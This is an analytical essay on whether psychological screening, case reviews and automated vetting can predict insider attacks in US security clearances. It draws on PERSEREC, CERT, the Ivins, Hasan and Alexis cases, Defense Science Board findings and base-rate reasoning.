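Clearance investigators ask very little about personality. After a series of studies, the government narrowed the mental health section of the clearance questionnaire in 2017 to a few matters, such as psychotic and bipolar disorders, two personality disorders, psychiatric hospitalization and court-ordered treatment. Because a psychological test might reveal more, the Defense Department asked PERSEREC whether it should test most or all military, civilian and contractor applicants to prevent deliberate attacks by insiders.

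*An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) draws on a review of the unclassified literature and telephone interviews with nine experts. The study did not test any applicants. Eight of the experts were clinical psychologists, and all nine came from organizations that use or study psychological screening, so they were likely to favor it.

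Baweja and colleagues first considered narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In an earlier PERSEREC study, experienced adjudicators had rated malignant narcissism, a form marked by aggression, sadism and antisocial behavior, as the personality disorder most dangerous to security. Baweja and colleagues also found research linking insider attacks to low agreeableness, introversion, a tendency to anger and grievance, poor social skills, substance abuse and some severe mental illnesses. Several of these are predispositions in the critical pathway model, a popular account of how trusted employees turn against their employers.

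Some of the research behind this list was on ordinary workers. One study of customer service staff found that conscientious and agreeable people broke workplace rules less often, partly because agreeable people were more satisfied with their jobs. Much of the research on insider attacks came from case studies of people who had already attacked, and their psychological data was often gathered after the attacks.

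Baweja and colleagues call the evidence that such traits are relevant "unequivocal", but acknowledge that it gives little idea of how strong the connection is or how widely it holds. Case studies have yielded no single profile of an attacker, and nobody knows how narcissistic someone must be before the risk rises. Introversion and narcissism are also common, so a test for them would produce many false positives. Baweja and colleagues expect the links between traits and attacks to be small on average, though comparable to the accepted link between intelligence and success at work.

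### Applicants who fake

Between 24 and 50 percent of job applicants deliberately distort their answers to look better, according to research cited by Baweja and colleagues. Some hide psychological problems, and others claim virtues they think the employer wants. An infiltrator has the strongest motive to do this. Some websites already explain how to falsify test results, and Baweja and colleagues saw a distinct possibility that many applicants would use them if the department made testing compulsory on a large scale.

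Test designers have responded with validity scales, which are groups of questions inside a test that show when a set of answers is suspicious. For example, someone who denies ever having felt irritated is probably not being candid. The authors recommended that any screening program include tests with well-validated scales of this kind, as part of a broader assessment. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire on personality and mental disorder, is one such test. The authors also noted that separate questionnaires meant to measure the wish to look good have drawn criticism for measuring conscientiousness and anxiety instead.

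A validity scale can show that a score is unreliable, but not what the true score is or why someone exaggerated. If a quarter to a half of applicants distort their answers, even a perfect scale would flag that many people, nearly all of them ordinary candidates trying to make a good impression. The Federal Aviation Administration deals with this by testing in stages. Every candidate for air traffic controller takes the MMPI. Those who cross certain thresholds may have to retake it and may also see a psychologist. If their first answers looked defensive, the retest comes with a warning to be honest. The second stage depends on having enough psychologists for the people flagged in the first.

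Employers can avoid self-reports by having a clinician rate each applicant after an interview. PERSEREC helped develop such a procedure for security risks, and the Department of Energy tried it. Clinicians thought it useful, but it took at least three hours per person. Rating each of roughly four million clearance holders once would take more than 12 million hours, or a year of full-time work by about 6,000 clinicians. Applicants can also be deceptive in an interview, although deceiving a skilled clinician may be harder than giving false answers on a form.

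### Why PERSEREC advised against testing everyone

Baweja and colleagues concluded that large-scale psychological screening was premature. They warned that, besides being costly and vulnerable to faking, it could harm morale, discourage people from seeking treatment, and exclude people who would do a particular job well under the right manager.

The authors argued for more limited screening because catching even one attacker would matter a great deal and an attack could cost more than the tests. All nine experts wanted the department to screen more applicants than it did, but not every applicant. The authors recommended starting with the posts where an insider could do the most harm, then using the first results to choose a smaller group for full evaluation. They also wanted psychological assessments during a person's career when colleagues or supervisors reported a concern, because risk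 changes over time.

Choosing which posts to screen by the damage an insider could do is easier to defend than choosing people by their traits. It makes each correct flag more valuable and limits how many people mistaken flags can hurt. But it doesn't make the test more accurate, and failures may be just as rare in the most sensitive posts as elsewhere.

One proposal was to study more common misconduct at work, such as the rule-breaking that may come before an attack. An employer would measure how often it happened before and after introducing the tests. A fall in misconduct would be good evidence that the testing program had some effect, provided that nothing else had changed. It would not show that the tests had prevented attacks unless researchers could establish that the same people commit both.

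Baweja and colleagues wrote that such before-and-after studies were extremely rare in 2019 and that organizations that did them seldom published the results. They also urged the department to review the classified research, since some of the experts had suggested it contained useful methods. PERSEREC closed on October 1, 2024.

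## Warning signs found after the attack, 1975 to 2022

Much of the research behind PERSEREC's 2019 report consisted of retrospective case reviews, in which researchers start from known failures and search each person's past for warning signs. Official inquiries into a single attack work the same way.

Retrospective reviews dominate the field mainly because prospective studies are so slow. If one employee in 100,000 attacks over a career, researchers would have to assess 100,000 people and follow them to retirement to expect to see one attack. After an attack, investigators can also obtain medical files and private messages that no employer could have read beforehand, and colleagues begin to talk about worries they had kept to themselves. The public also demands an explanation. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, note that inquiries followed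 each of the major American cases and found, with hindsight, that someone had missed a warning.

### Forty-nine saboteurs

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), an early review of multiple cases, examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which current or former employees or contractors used computers to sabotage an organization or harm someone. The US Secret Service, which investigates computer fraud, conducted the study with CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University.

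The researchers found the cases in news and court databases and in Secret Service files. They worked backward from the damage to when the insider first thought of causing it, using court and investigative records and interviews. They interviewed people from 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices, but only one insider. They then answered several hundred set questions about each case, including questions on planning, personal history, technical skill and the employer's response.

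In one case, a system administrator at a defense manufacturer was angry that his role had shrunk. He moved the company's most important software onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his colleagues, a program he had planted deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

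The percentages below leave out cases with no information on the question.

| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A particular event or series of events triggered the attack | 92% |
| The insider held a grievance | 85% |
| The insider's behavior had already caused someone concern | 80% |
| Others saw the insider as disgruntled | 57% |
| The insider's planning was noticeable | 37% |
| Someone else knew of the insider's plans, intentions or activities | 31% |
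| The insider had a previous arrest | 30% |
| The insider had threatened to do harm | 20% |

In 97 percent of the cases where an insider's behavior had caused concern, people at work had noticed it. The behavior included lateness, truancy, arguments with coworkers and poor performance. Any large employer has many people who are often late or quarrel with their colleagues, so noticing such behavior did not necessarily give employers ample warning.

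Keeney and colleagues warned that their cases might not be representative, because many organizations keep such incidents quiet. The known cases may also make warning signs look more common than they are. An employee who has openly fought with his boss is an obvious suspect, so his case is more likely to reach court than that of a quiet employee who did the same damage.

Some of the most useful findings were unrelated to personality. In 26 percent of cases, the insider was able to attack after leaving because the employer had not disabled his or her access. Employers can fix that without having to predict anyone's behavior.

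### The critical pathway

Shaw and Sellers combined findings like these into the critical pathway model, which they set out in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015. The model has four elements, in roughly the order in which they appear in a person's life:

1. *Predispositions* are what a person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder, a drinking problem, poor social skills, a record of breaking rules or ties to an adversary.
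2. *Stressors* are personal, professional or financial events that put pressure on someone with these weaknesses.
3. *Concerning behaviors* are visible signs of trouble, such as security violations, outbursts or unreported foreign travel.
4. *Problematic organizational responses* include ignoring the behavior, investigating it badly or reacting so harshly that the person becomes angrier.

Shaw and Sellers argue that the risk of a hostile act rises as these factors accumulate, though a good manager or a change in circumstances can still take someone off the path. Their example of an employer making matters worse involves a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications. He hacked the company several years later and said afterwards that his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

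One of their figures on this last element is doubtful. They write that dismissed employees committed more than 80 percent of sabotage against critical infrastructure systems. Among the insiders Keeney and colleagues studied, 59 percent no longer held their jobs, and employers had fired or laid off 55 percent of those, or about a third of the total.

Shaw and Sellers cautioned that "only a small minority of persons with these characteristics or experiences" go on to attack, and only after further stress. They described the science of security risk as in its infancy and its ability to predict as not well established. In his preface to the report by Baweja and colleagues, PERSEREC's director called the model a descriptive framework rather than a predictive one.

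The model is easy to apply after the fact because its categories are broad. One of Shaw and Sellers's examples of stress is Thomas Dolce, an Army employee convicted of espionage. His mother had died suddenly, and his wife then spent about three years dying of cancer. Many people his age have suffered comparable losses. Shaw and Sellers even fit Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780, into all four categories.

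They also assert that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." A collection of attackers cannot establish this, particularly when the researchers were looking for maladjustment. Their more modest practical proposal is to use the model to assess employees who have already come to security staff's attention, perhaps by giving points for each problem, and to decide which cases to investigate first. Attackers are presumably more common in that group than in the whole workforce, so a weak indicator is more useful there.

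### Most attackers, but few of the people like them

Eighty percent of the saboteurs had caused concern before they attacked, which is the sign's sensitivity. The positive predictive value, the share of employees causing concern who will attack, cannot be calculated from this figure alone and can be tiny.

Suppose that one employee in 100,000 will attack, and that a sign appears in 80 percent of attackers and 5 percent of everyone else. Only the 80 percent has any basis in Keeney and colleagues' data. In a workforce of a million, the numbers would be:

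| | Will attack | Will not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the sign | 8 | 50,000 | 50,008 |
| Does not show it | 2 | 949,990 | 949,992 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

An employee who shows the sign is about 76 times as likely to attack as one who does not. Yet by Bayes' theorem, that employee's chance of attacking is only about 1 in 6,250. For at least half of the employees who show the sign to be future attackers, no more than eight of the 999,990 harmless employees could show it.

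The assumed 5 percent is probably too low if the sign includes lateness and arguments. If 30 percent of harmless employees showed it, the chance would fall to about 1 in 37,500. If 80 percent did, the sign would not help distinguish attackers from other employees, but a review of attackers alone would still produce the same finding.

A comparison group would show how much a warning sign raises the risk of an attack. For each saboteur, researchers could choose several people in similar jobs who had not attacked, and answer the same questions about them from the same kinds of records. Ideally, the people coding the files would not know which ones belonged to saboteurs.

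Keeney and colleagues had no comparison group. A few researchers have used one, including some who compared caught spies' finances with those of similar people who had not spied. By 2022 the developers of the critical pathway model had run a pilot comparison using a risk score based on it. Employees believed to be sound averaged about 15 points, those referred for investigation 27, and known offenders 52. The differences are in the expected direction, but we can't tell from averages how many sound employees scored as high as offenders. Offenders' scores may also be inflated because investigators had searched their lives more closely.

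### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

Even with a comparison group, researchers would have to deal with hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this bias with students in Israel.

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, another described a near-riot in Atlanta, and two others described psychotherapy patients. Some students read only the passage. The others were split into groups, and each group also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. For most of these groups, that outcome was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been,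 given the facts in the passage.

Learning an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of about 11 percentage points. For example, students who did not know how the Gurkha war ended gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while students told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage they read mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

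Fischhoff next asked students who had been given an outcome to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated it about 9 points more likely than students who had not been told. In the third experiment, students who had been given an outcome tried to guess how students who did not know it had answered, and their guesses were again too high for most of the reported outcomes.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The bias may therefore be weak when people read short passages about events that mean nothing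 to them. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many real settings, including clinical diagnosis and court cases, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

Hindsight can affect a case review before the researchers open a file. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had taken place. Similarly, a coworker interviewed after an attack may sincerely remember having been worried by a quarrel that seemed trivial at the time. The investigator, who is trying to explain the attack, asks more about the quarrel than about years of ordinary conduct. The quarrel then becomes prominent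 in the file, and a researcher who codes the file records it as a warning sign, though everyone involved may be honest.

Shaw and Sellers's warning signs for Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, include her summers with family in Puerto Rico and her junior year of college in Madrid, where they suggest Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. Marta Velazquez in fact recruited her later, in graduate school. The year in Madrid seems significant only to someone who already knows that Montes became a spy.

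Documents written before an attack are more reliable than memories because later knowledge cannot change them. One saboteur studied by Keeney and colleagues had emailed his employer that he would do a task "with very little effort and no attention to detail". Investigators may still have picked out that message from all the others because they knew about the attack.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

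Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, joined the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1980. In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and sickened 17 others. The FBI concluded that Ivins had prepared and mailed the letters alone. He killed himself in July 2008, after learning that the Justice Department planned to indict him.

In 2009 a federal judge authorized a panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing another attack. According to CBS News' *Panel*, the group found that he had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him. It concluded that if officials had known, this history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance, and so from working with anthrax. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) quotes the panel's conclusion that the attacks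 "could have been anticipated".

Officials did not know about Ivins's psychiatric history because he left it off his annual medical forms. But he had named a psychiatrist he saw about a year before he was hired, and had signed waivers allowing access to his medical records. The background investigators never interviewed her or read her files.

Some of the panel's other evidence dates from about six years after the letters, too late to have served as a warning. The panel criticized colleagues who saw Ivins deteriorate in the final months of his career, when he got a black eye in a drunken fall, but did not report it. The FBI was investigating him by then, which may help to explain his condition.

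The federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had meanwhile considered whether more screening would stop the next attacker. Its 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, examined whether everyone who worked with select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that federal rules restrict, should have to join a reliability program like the one for nuclear weapons. The program might include personality tests and other psychological evaluations, polygraphs and continuing observation.

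The board advised against it. It found "very little evidence" that many of the additional assessments could detect dangerous people or the traits that made them dangerous. It also feared that such a program would drive good scientists out of the field, or research out of the country, and might harm public health and security more than an insider would. Controls that work for warheads are less suited to germs, because a scientist can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample and most of the restricted organisms occur in nature. The board preferred to improve existing background checks and strengthen responsibility and leadership in each laboratory. In a presentation the year before, NSABB (2008) had acknowledged that it is difficult to know what a reliability program has prevented.

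After 2001 the government introduced a Security Risk Assessment for people with access to select agents, which checked for criminal records, terrorist ties and other fixed grounds for exclusion. According to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), the government had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6 percent, and 22 of those applicants won on appeal. The biosecurity board took the low rejection rate as evidence that laboratories were already choosing their staff well. The Council pointed out that it could equally mean the assessment was too lax. Nobody could tell which explanation was right without knowing how many applicants were dangerous. The assessment excluded people who had been committed to a mental institution but not those who sought treatment voluntarily, so seeing a psychiatrist, as Ivins had, would not by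 itself bar an applicant.

The panel and the board can both be right. If Ivins was the attacker, enforcing the clearance rules could have kept him away from anthrax. But the panel studied one man whose guilt it took as given, while the board asked whether tests could identify an unknown attacker among thousands of scientists. A review of one case cannot show how many harmless colleagues with psychiatric histories the same standard would have excluded. None of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

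There are also doubts about whether Ivins was guilty. Because he died, no court tested the evidence, and the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, as the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) records. The blog emptywheel (2011) quotes that review's finding that the flask the FBI had linked to the letters was not the immediate source of the spores in them. If the mailed spores did come from the flask, someone must have grown and purified another batch. This does not clear Ivins, but the extra step needs explaining. Many other people had access to anthrax, according to ProPublica's *Secret Reports*, and the panel's chairman had consulted with the FBI on the investigation.

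The panel also treated Ivins's psychology as evidence against him. It found the FBI's case persuasive and described him as "psychologically disposed to undertake the mailings", according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, a commentary in The Hospitalist, objected to this kind of inference. The inference is close to circular when combined with the lesson about screening, because it uses his history as evidence of his guilt and then uses his guilt to show that his history was a warning. If he was innocent, he was a false positive, and rejecting him in 1980 would not have stopped the letters.

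### Reports that nobody acted on

Case reviews are much better evidence of what organizations did with information they already had. Whatever Ivins did in 2001, investigators had the name of his psychiatrist and did not contact her. Chelsea Manning, a soldier, gave a huge quantity of classified material to WikiLeaks in 2010. According to Shaw and Sellers, the Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her. After a violent episode and a demotion, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified information.

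These were failures to act rather than failures to predict. A reviewer can use dated documents to establish what officials knew, what the rules required and what the officials did. The reviewer doesn't need a comparison group to show, for example, that an investigator skipped an interview.

Reports about a specific plan can also be far more informative than general signs of unhappiness. In 31 percent of Keeney and colleagues' cases, someone else knew something about what the insider intended or was doing. Suppose that one harmless employee in 10,000 gives a colleague similar grounds for suspicion. In the workforce of a million, about three attackers and 100 harmless people would do so, and roughly one report in 33 would concern a real attacker. Those odds do not justify punishing anyone, but they do justify having a threat management team, which assesses such reports, look into each one.

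Hindsight can still mislead a reviewer about how badly managers behaved, because an inquiry usually examines only the report that came before an attack. The same managers may have received hundreds of similar reports that no attack followed. Acting on a mistaken report can ruin an innocent person. HSToday's *Four Reasons Why It Will Be Harder to Catch the Next Insider* describes Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist whom officials falsely accused in 2014 of illegally obtaining information about the nation's dams. She could not return to work even after prosecutors dropped the charges. Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist arrested in 2015, was also cleared but lost his savings. According to the article, people whom colleagues dislike are more likely to be reported, while likeable people, including some spies, attract less scrutiny. Encouraging more reports may therefore bring in more complaints about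 unpopular employees without exposing a well-liked spy.

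## Fort Hood, the Washington Navy Yard and continuous vetting, 2009 to 2026

Nidal Hasan and Aaron Alexis both held Secret clearances when they attacked American military bases. Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, on November 5, 2009. Alexis, a computer technician working for a contractor, killed 12 at the Washington Navy Yard on September 16, 2013. In both cases, people had noticed alarming behavior beforehand, and some had recorded it. Official reviewers had to decide whether the government had failed to predict the attacks or failed to pass on what its own people knew. Their conclusions led to the automated checks the government now runs on people with clearances.

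### What the Army and the FBI knew about Hasan

Hasan trained in psychiatry at Walter Reed Army Medical Center from 2003 to 2007 and then began a fellowship at the military's medical university. During his residency, a supervisor tried twice to persuade him to leave the Army. His draft slides for a required talk on psychiatry consisted almost entirely of Koran references and contained no medical terms. In August 2007 an instructor stopped another of his presentations after two minutes because the class had erupted in protest. Classmates heard him justify suicide bombings and say that his religion took precedence over the Constitution. He wrote three times that Muslim Americans in the military might be prone to killing fellow service members.

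An instructor and a colleague each called Nidal Hasan a "ticking time bomb", according to *A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), a report by the two senior members of a Senate committee. He was also a poor doctor. His program directors ranked him in the bottom quarter, and he was sometimes unreachable when on call. But his formal evaluations praised his research on Islam and terrorism, and the Army promoted him to major in May 2009. Some superiors thought his projects fell within academic freedom or helped others understand Muslim culture. The officer who assigned him to Fort Hood told a colleague at the base, "you're getting our worst." Other superiors wanted him there because the base had many psychiatrists who could monitor him.

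The clearance system detected none of this. Hasan's Secret clearance was based on a February 2008 check of government, police and credit records, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Independent Review Related to Fort Hood* (January 2010). Investigators did not interview him, his supervisors or his coworkers, and the rules did not require them to.

The FBI had separate information from Hasan's messages to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric in Yemen whom its San Diego office was investigating. Hasan first wrote to him on December 17, 2008, and over the next six months sent 16 messages and received two replies. The Webster Commission, led by a former director of the FBI and CIA at the FBI's request, reconstructed how the FBI handled the messages. On January 7, 2009, after the first two, San Diego asked the Washington office to look into Hasan. Seven weeks later, a supervisor there assigned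 the request to an investigator on loan from the Defense Department, who first read it about 90 days later, on May 27.

He finished the inquiry in four hours. He had access to about 65 pages of Hasan's personnel file, including the flattering evaluations, but not to the local files that recorded Hasan's probation and poor attendance. He concluded that Hasan was writing to Aulaqi for research. He and his supervisor decided against interviewing Hasan or Hasan's superiors, because an interview might expose the investigation of Aulaqi and damage Hasan's career. The San Diego office thought the work "slim", asked about it once or twice and then dropped the matter.

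FBI staff in Washington did not know that Hasan had kept writing to Aulaqi, and those in San Diego had not connected his later messages with the first two. The FBI's software could not link messages from the same sender automatically, so the two people reviewing Aulaqi's communications relied on memory, notes and a spreadsheet that did not include Hasan. They had reviewed more than 20,000 documents by his last message in June. On May 31, Hasan had sent Aulaqi an argument that suicide bombing could be permissible even if it killed innocent people, which the reviewers marked as not of interest.

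### Did the reviews blame prediction or sharing?

The 2010 review, led by former Army Secretary Togo West and retired Admiral Vern Clark, found that the policies that applied to Hasan were generally adequate but that several officers had not followed them. Some signs had been "clearly missed; others ignored." The review also criticized the department's guidance for leaving out key indicators of violence, and recommended a risk assessment tool for commanders and a constantly updated catalogue of warning signs. The remedy for the officers' failures is to write honest evaluations and act on them. The recommendations, however, depend on a better list helping a commander recognize the next attacker, and the review did not show that such a list was possible.

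Lieberman and Collins put more weight on the failure to share information and act on it. They concluded that nobody in the government knew the time, place or nature of the attack, but the FBI and the Defense Department together knew enough to recognize Hasan's extremism. They thought the military should already have disciplined or discharged him for what he had said and done in front of his superiors. Doing so would not have required predicting a shooting.

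The Webster Commission's staff tested the point more directly by searching the FBI's databases as an agent could have done on four dates between Hasan's first message and the day before the attack. They found no suggestion of impending wrongdoing, and concluded that monitoring his email account in the final weeks would not have produced usable evidence of imminent violence. With better information sharing, Hasan might therefore have lost his clearance or his commission, but the FBI would still not have known that he was about to kill anyone.

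Sharing records would also have helped only if they were accurate. The Washington investigator obtained Hasan's evaluations, but they misled him. Calling one of Hasan's colleagues would probably have been more useful than another database.

Lieberman and Collins tried to avoid hindsight bias by judging officials only on information they had at the time. As in the Ivins case, nobody counted how many other people had behaved similarly and hurt no one. That number matters little to the case for discharging Hasan, which rested on his conduct, but it matters a great deal for predicting attacks from similar conduct.

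### The Defense Science Board on prediction

In 2011 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, how to predict violence by people with access to its bases. A task force spent nine months on the question and heard more than 50 briefings on subjects including facial expressions, brain measurement and data mining. The board's report, *Predicting Violent Behavior* (2012), stated that there is "no effective formula for predicting violent behavior with any degree of accuracy" and recommended that the Pentagon aim for prevention instead.

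After Fort Hood, the Pentagon told commanders to watch for the behaviors listed in the adjudicative guidelines for security clearances until it had a better list. The board's task force found "little to no relationship" between those guidelines and targeted violence, meaning planned attacks on chosen people or places. That is unsurprising, since officials wrote the guidelines to protect secrets and had little direct evidence even on that subject. The task force did not describe the analysis behind its finding, so the finding is better read as expert judgment than as a measured correlation.

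It was skeptical of any checklist used by untrained people. Checklists produce many false positives, and the resulting stigma makes people reluctant to report their colleagues. Checklists also go out of date, because someone planning an attack can read the list and avoid the behavior on it.

The task force considered extending the Personnel Reliability Program, with its medical reviews and constant observation, from nuclear duties to the whole department, but decided against it. The program had permanently removed 310 of 16,498 people in 2007 and 1,230 of 15,786 in 2009, for reasons such as alcohol, debt or a voluntary exit. The rise from under 2 percent to almost 8 percent probably reflects changes in how strictly officials applied the rules as well as in behavior. How many of those removed would have failed, and how many of those who stayed would fail, cannot be determined from these figures.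 The program also depended on background investigations up to five years apart, and the board believed that most attackers turn to violence in less time.

An appendix called "Prediction: Why It Won't Work" uses a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, ten of whom are capable of an attack like Hasan's. In this example, a test that catches eight of the ten also flags 1,598 harmless people. The figures come from the National Research Council's polygraph example, with violent people in place of spies, so the appendix adds no new evidence about violence. The statistician Stephen Fienberg had briefed the task force on the polygraph study. The board stressed that no real test came close to the accuracy assumed in the example.

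The example also favors screening because it assumes a high rate of potential mass killers. At one in 1,000, an active-duty force of about 1.4 million would contain 1,400 of them. The ten people in the example are also only capable of an attack, and most might never carry one out.

Real data on violence by soldiers appeared a few years later. Rosellini and colleagues used machine learning on Army personnel records to estimate each soldier's risk of committing a major violent crime outside the family. Berntson, a psychologist who had served on the task force, reworked their results in *Predicting Violent Behavior*, an essay with the same title as the report. He asked what would happen if the Army acted on the 5 percent of soldiers with the highest estimated risk. The table gives his figures for two groups of soldiers.

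| | Base rate | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army model, 2004–2009 | 1 in 169 | 2,020 | 3,751 | 46,732 | 4.1% |
| Army model, 2011–2013 | 1 in 2,703 | 8 | 8 | 2,154 | 0.4% |

The model worked well by the usual standards of research. In the first group, soldiers in the top 5 percent of predicted risk were about ten times as likely as the others to commit a violent crime. The model did at least as well on a later group that was not used to build it, though that group included only 16 offenders. Still, 96 percent of the soldiers flagged in the first group and 99.6 percent in the second committed no such crime. Berntson calls these figures false alarm rates, but they are shares of the soldiers flagged. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-offenders who were flagged, was about 5 percent.

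He concluded that such a model may help set policy for large groups but cannot identify the individuals who will offend. The Army could accept a 4 percent hit rate when deciding where to offer counseling, but not when deciding whom to discharge. Mass shootings are also far rarer than the crimes in the study, and the results do not show that the same traits predict them.

### Threat management

The Defense Science Board proposed that every military service set up a threat management unit. Such a unit does not screen the workforce. It waits for someone to report a worrying act or statement, finds out what the person intends and is able to do, and then tries to change the situation. Police officers usually lead it, with help from psychologists, lawyers and personnel staff. The board suggested that anyone receiving a report begin with five questions:

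- Has the person mentioned suicide?
- Has the person mentioned thoughts or plans of violence?
- Has the person's behavior raised concern about violence or about his or her own well-being?
- Does the person have a weapon, or is he or she trying to get one without good reason?
- Is the person seriously disrupting the workplace?

The method assumes that an attacker has to plan and prepare, and that other people can observe some of the preparation. That is why the board could write that no formula can predict violence and still list "There is no way to predict targeted violence" among common misperceptions. The first statement is about formulas applied to everyone, whereas a unit investigating a man who has written a list of coworkers to kill starts with far better information.

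The board described one such case from 2008, in which an employee of Los Angeles's water and power department gave a nurse the names of 16 coworkers he wanted to torture and kill. The police unit helped arrange an involuntary psychiatric evaluation, obtained restraining orders and kept checking on him after his release. In another case, students reported a roommate who was buying guns and drawing targets on pictures of them. Officers had no grounds to arrest him, so they tried to win his trust, and he agreed to enter a hospital. They later found a loaded handgun under his car seat.

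These teams cost little because they need few full-time staff. The Navy's was the only one the task force found in the Defense Department at the time. It had three full-time agents, two part-time analysts and a psychologist at headquarters, and 70 trained agents elsewhere who took cases alongside other work. The board reported that violence was averted in every case on which the unit was consulted.

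That record is weak evidence because most people who make threats never carry them out, so a unit can have a perfect record without preventing anything. If one in 1,000 people referred to a unit would attack without intervention, a unit that took 200 cases and did nothing would still have an 82 percent chance of seeing no attack. It is also unclear what counts as averted. In one of the board's own success stories, a Navy engineer who lost his clearance harassed his former colleagues for about two years. He did not attack them, but the police eventually arrested him for assaulting his girlfriend.

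The board admitted that nobody could count the attacks threat management units had prevented, yet wrote that "there can be no doubt" they had saved lives. It cited research that distinguished people who only wrote to members of Congress from those who went on to approach them. An approach is a useful proxy outcome, but it is not an attack. A fair test would have to compare a great many similar organizations with and without a unit. The case for threat management rests mainly on reasoning. The people it investigates have already done something specific, and a mistaken report usually leads to an interview or an offer of help rather than dismissal.

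### Aaron Alexis

Alexis joined the Navy Reserve in 2007 and received a Secret clearance the next year. Police in Seattle had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out the tires of a construction worker's car. The background investigation found the arrest, but the report sent to the Navy said he had deflated the tires and did not mention a gun. In 2010 police in Texas arrested him for firing a bullet through his ceiling into a neighbor's apartment. Prosecutors did not charge him, and his commanders dropped a plan to discharge him. He left in 2011 with an honorable discharge and kept his eligibility for a clearance. The government was not due to review it until ten years after granting it.

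A contractor then hired him to work on Navy computers. On August 7, 2013, in Newport, Rhode Island, he told police that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. The police reported this to the naval station, which took no further action. His employer withdrew his access for two days and spoke to his mother, who said he had been paranoid before. Managers sent him back to work without telling the government. He opened fire less than six weeks after his call to the police.

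The Pentagon ordered an internal review and an independent one, and the White House budget office led a third on vetting across the government. All three dealt mainly with information that existed but had not reached anyone who could act on it. The internal review called for automated checks between investigations and a central office to analyze reports about insiders. The independent review, led by former Pentagon official Paul Stockton and retired Admiral Eric Olson, argued that the department had focused too much on keeping outsiders off its bases. It also recommended reducing the number of people with clearances, which lowers the possible damage without requiring anyone to predict who will cause it. The White House review found that investigators often could not get full records from local police.

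The tire incident comes closest to a failure of prediction, since an adjudicator who had read about the gun might have refused the clearance. But by 2008 the arrest was four years old and had led to no conviction, and few people with such a record go on to commit murder. The events in Newport were more informative because they were recent and suggested that Alexis was ill at the time. His employer was required to report them. A report would probably have led the Navy to suspend his access, even if no one had suspected that he would become violent.

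### How continuous vetting works

For decades the government reinvestigated Top Secret clearance holders about every five years and Secret clearance holders about every ten. Continuous vetting replaces this with automated searches of criminal, terrorism, financial, travel and public records throughout a person's career. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background investigations, finished enrolling the Defense Department's cleared workforce of about 3.6 million people in October 2021.

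A new record, such as an arrest or a large unpaid debt, produces an alert. Staff first check that the record belongs to the right person, is serious enough to matter and is not already known to the government. They may then ask the person's employer or security office for an explanation, or open an investigation. An adjudicator applies the same guidelines as before. Short of revocation, the person usually stays in the job, sometimes after a warning or help with the problem, but the agency can suspend access while it investigates.

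The White House review reported a trial of an early version on 3,370 soldiers, Army civilians and contractors. The searches found unreported damaging information on about 730 of them (21.7 percent). The Army suspended or revoked the clearances of 100 people (about 3 percent) because their problems were so serious. The trial showed that an automated search could find problems people had not reported, years sooner than a periodic investigation would.

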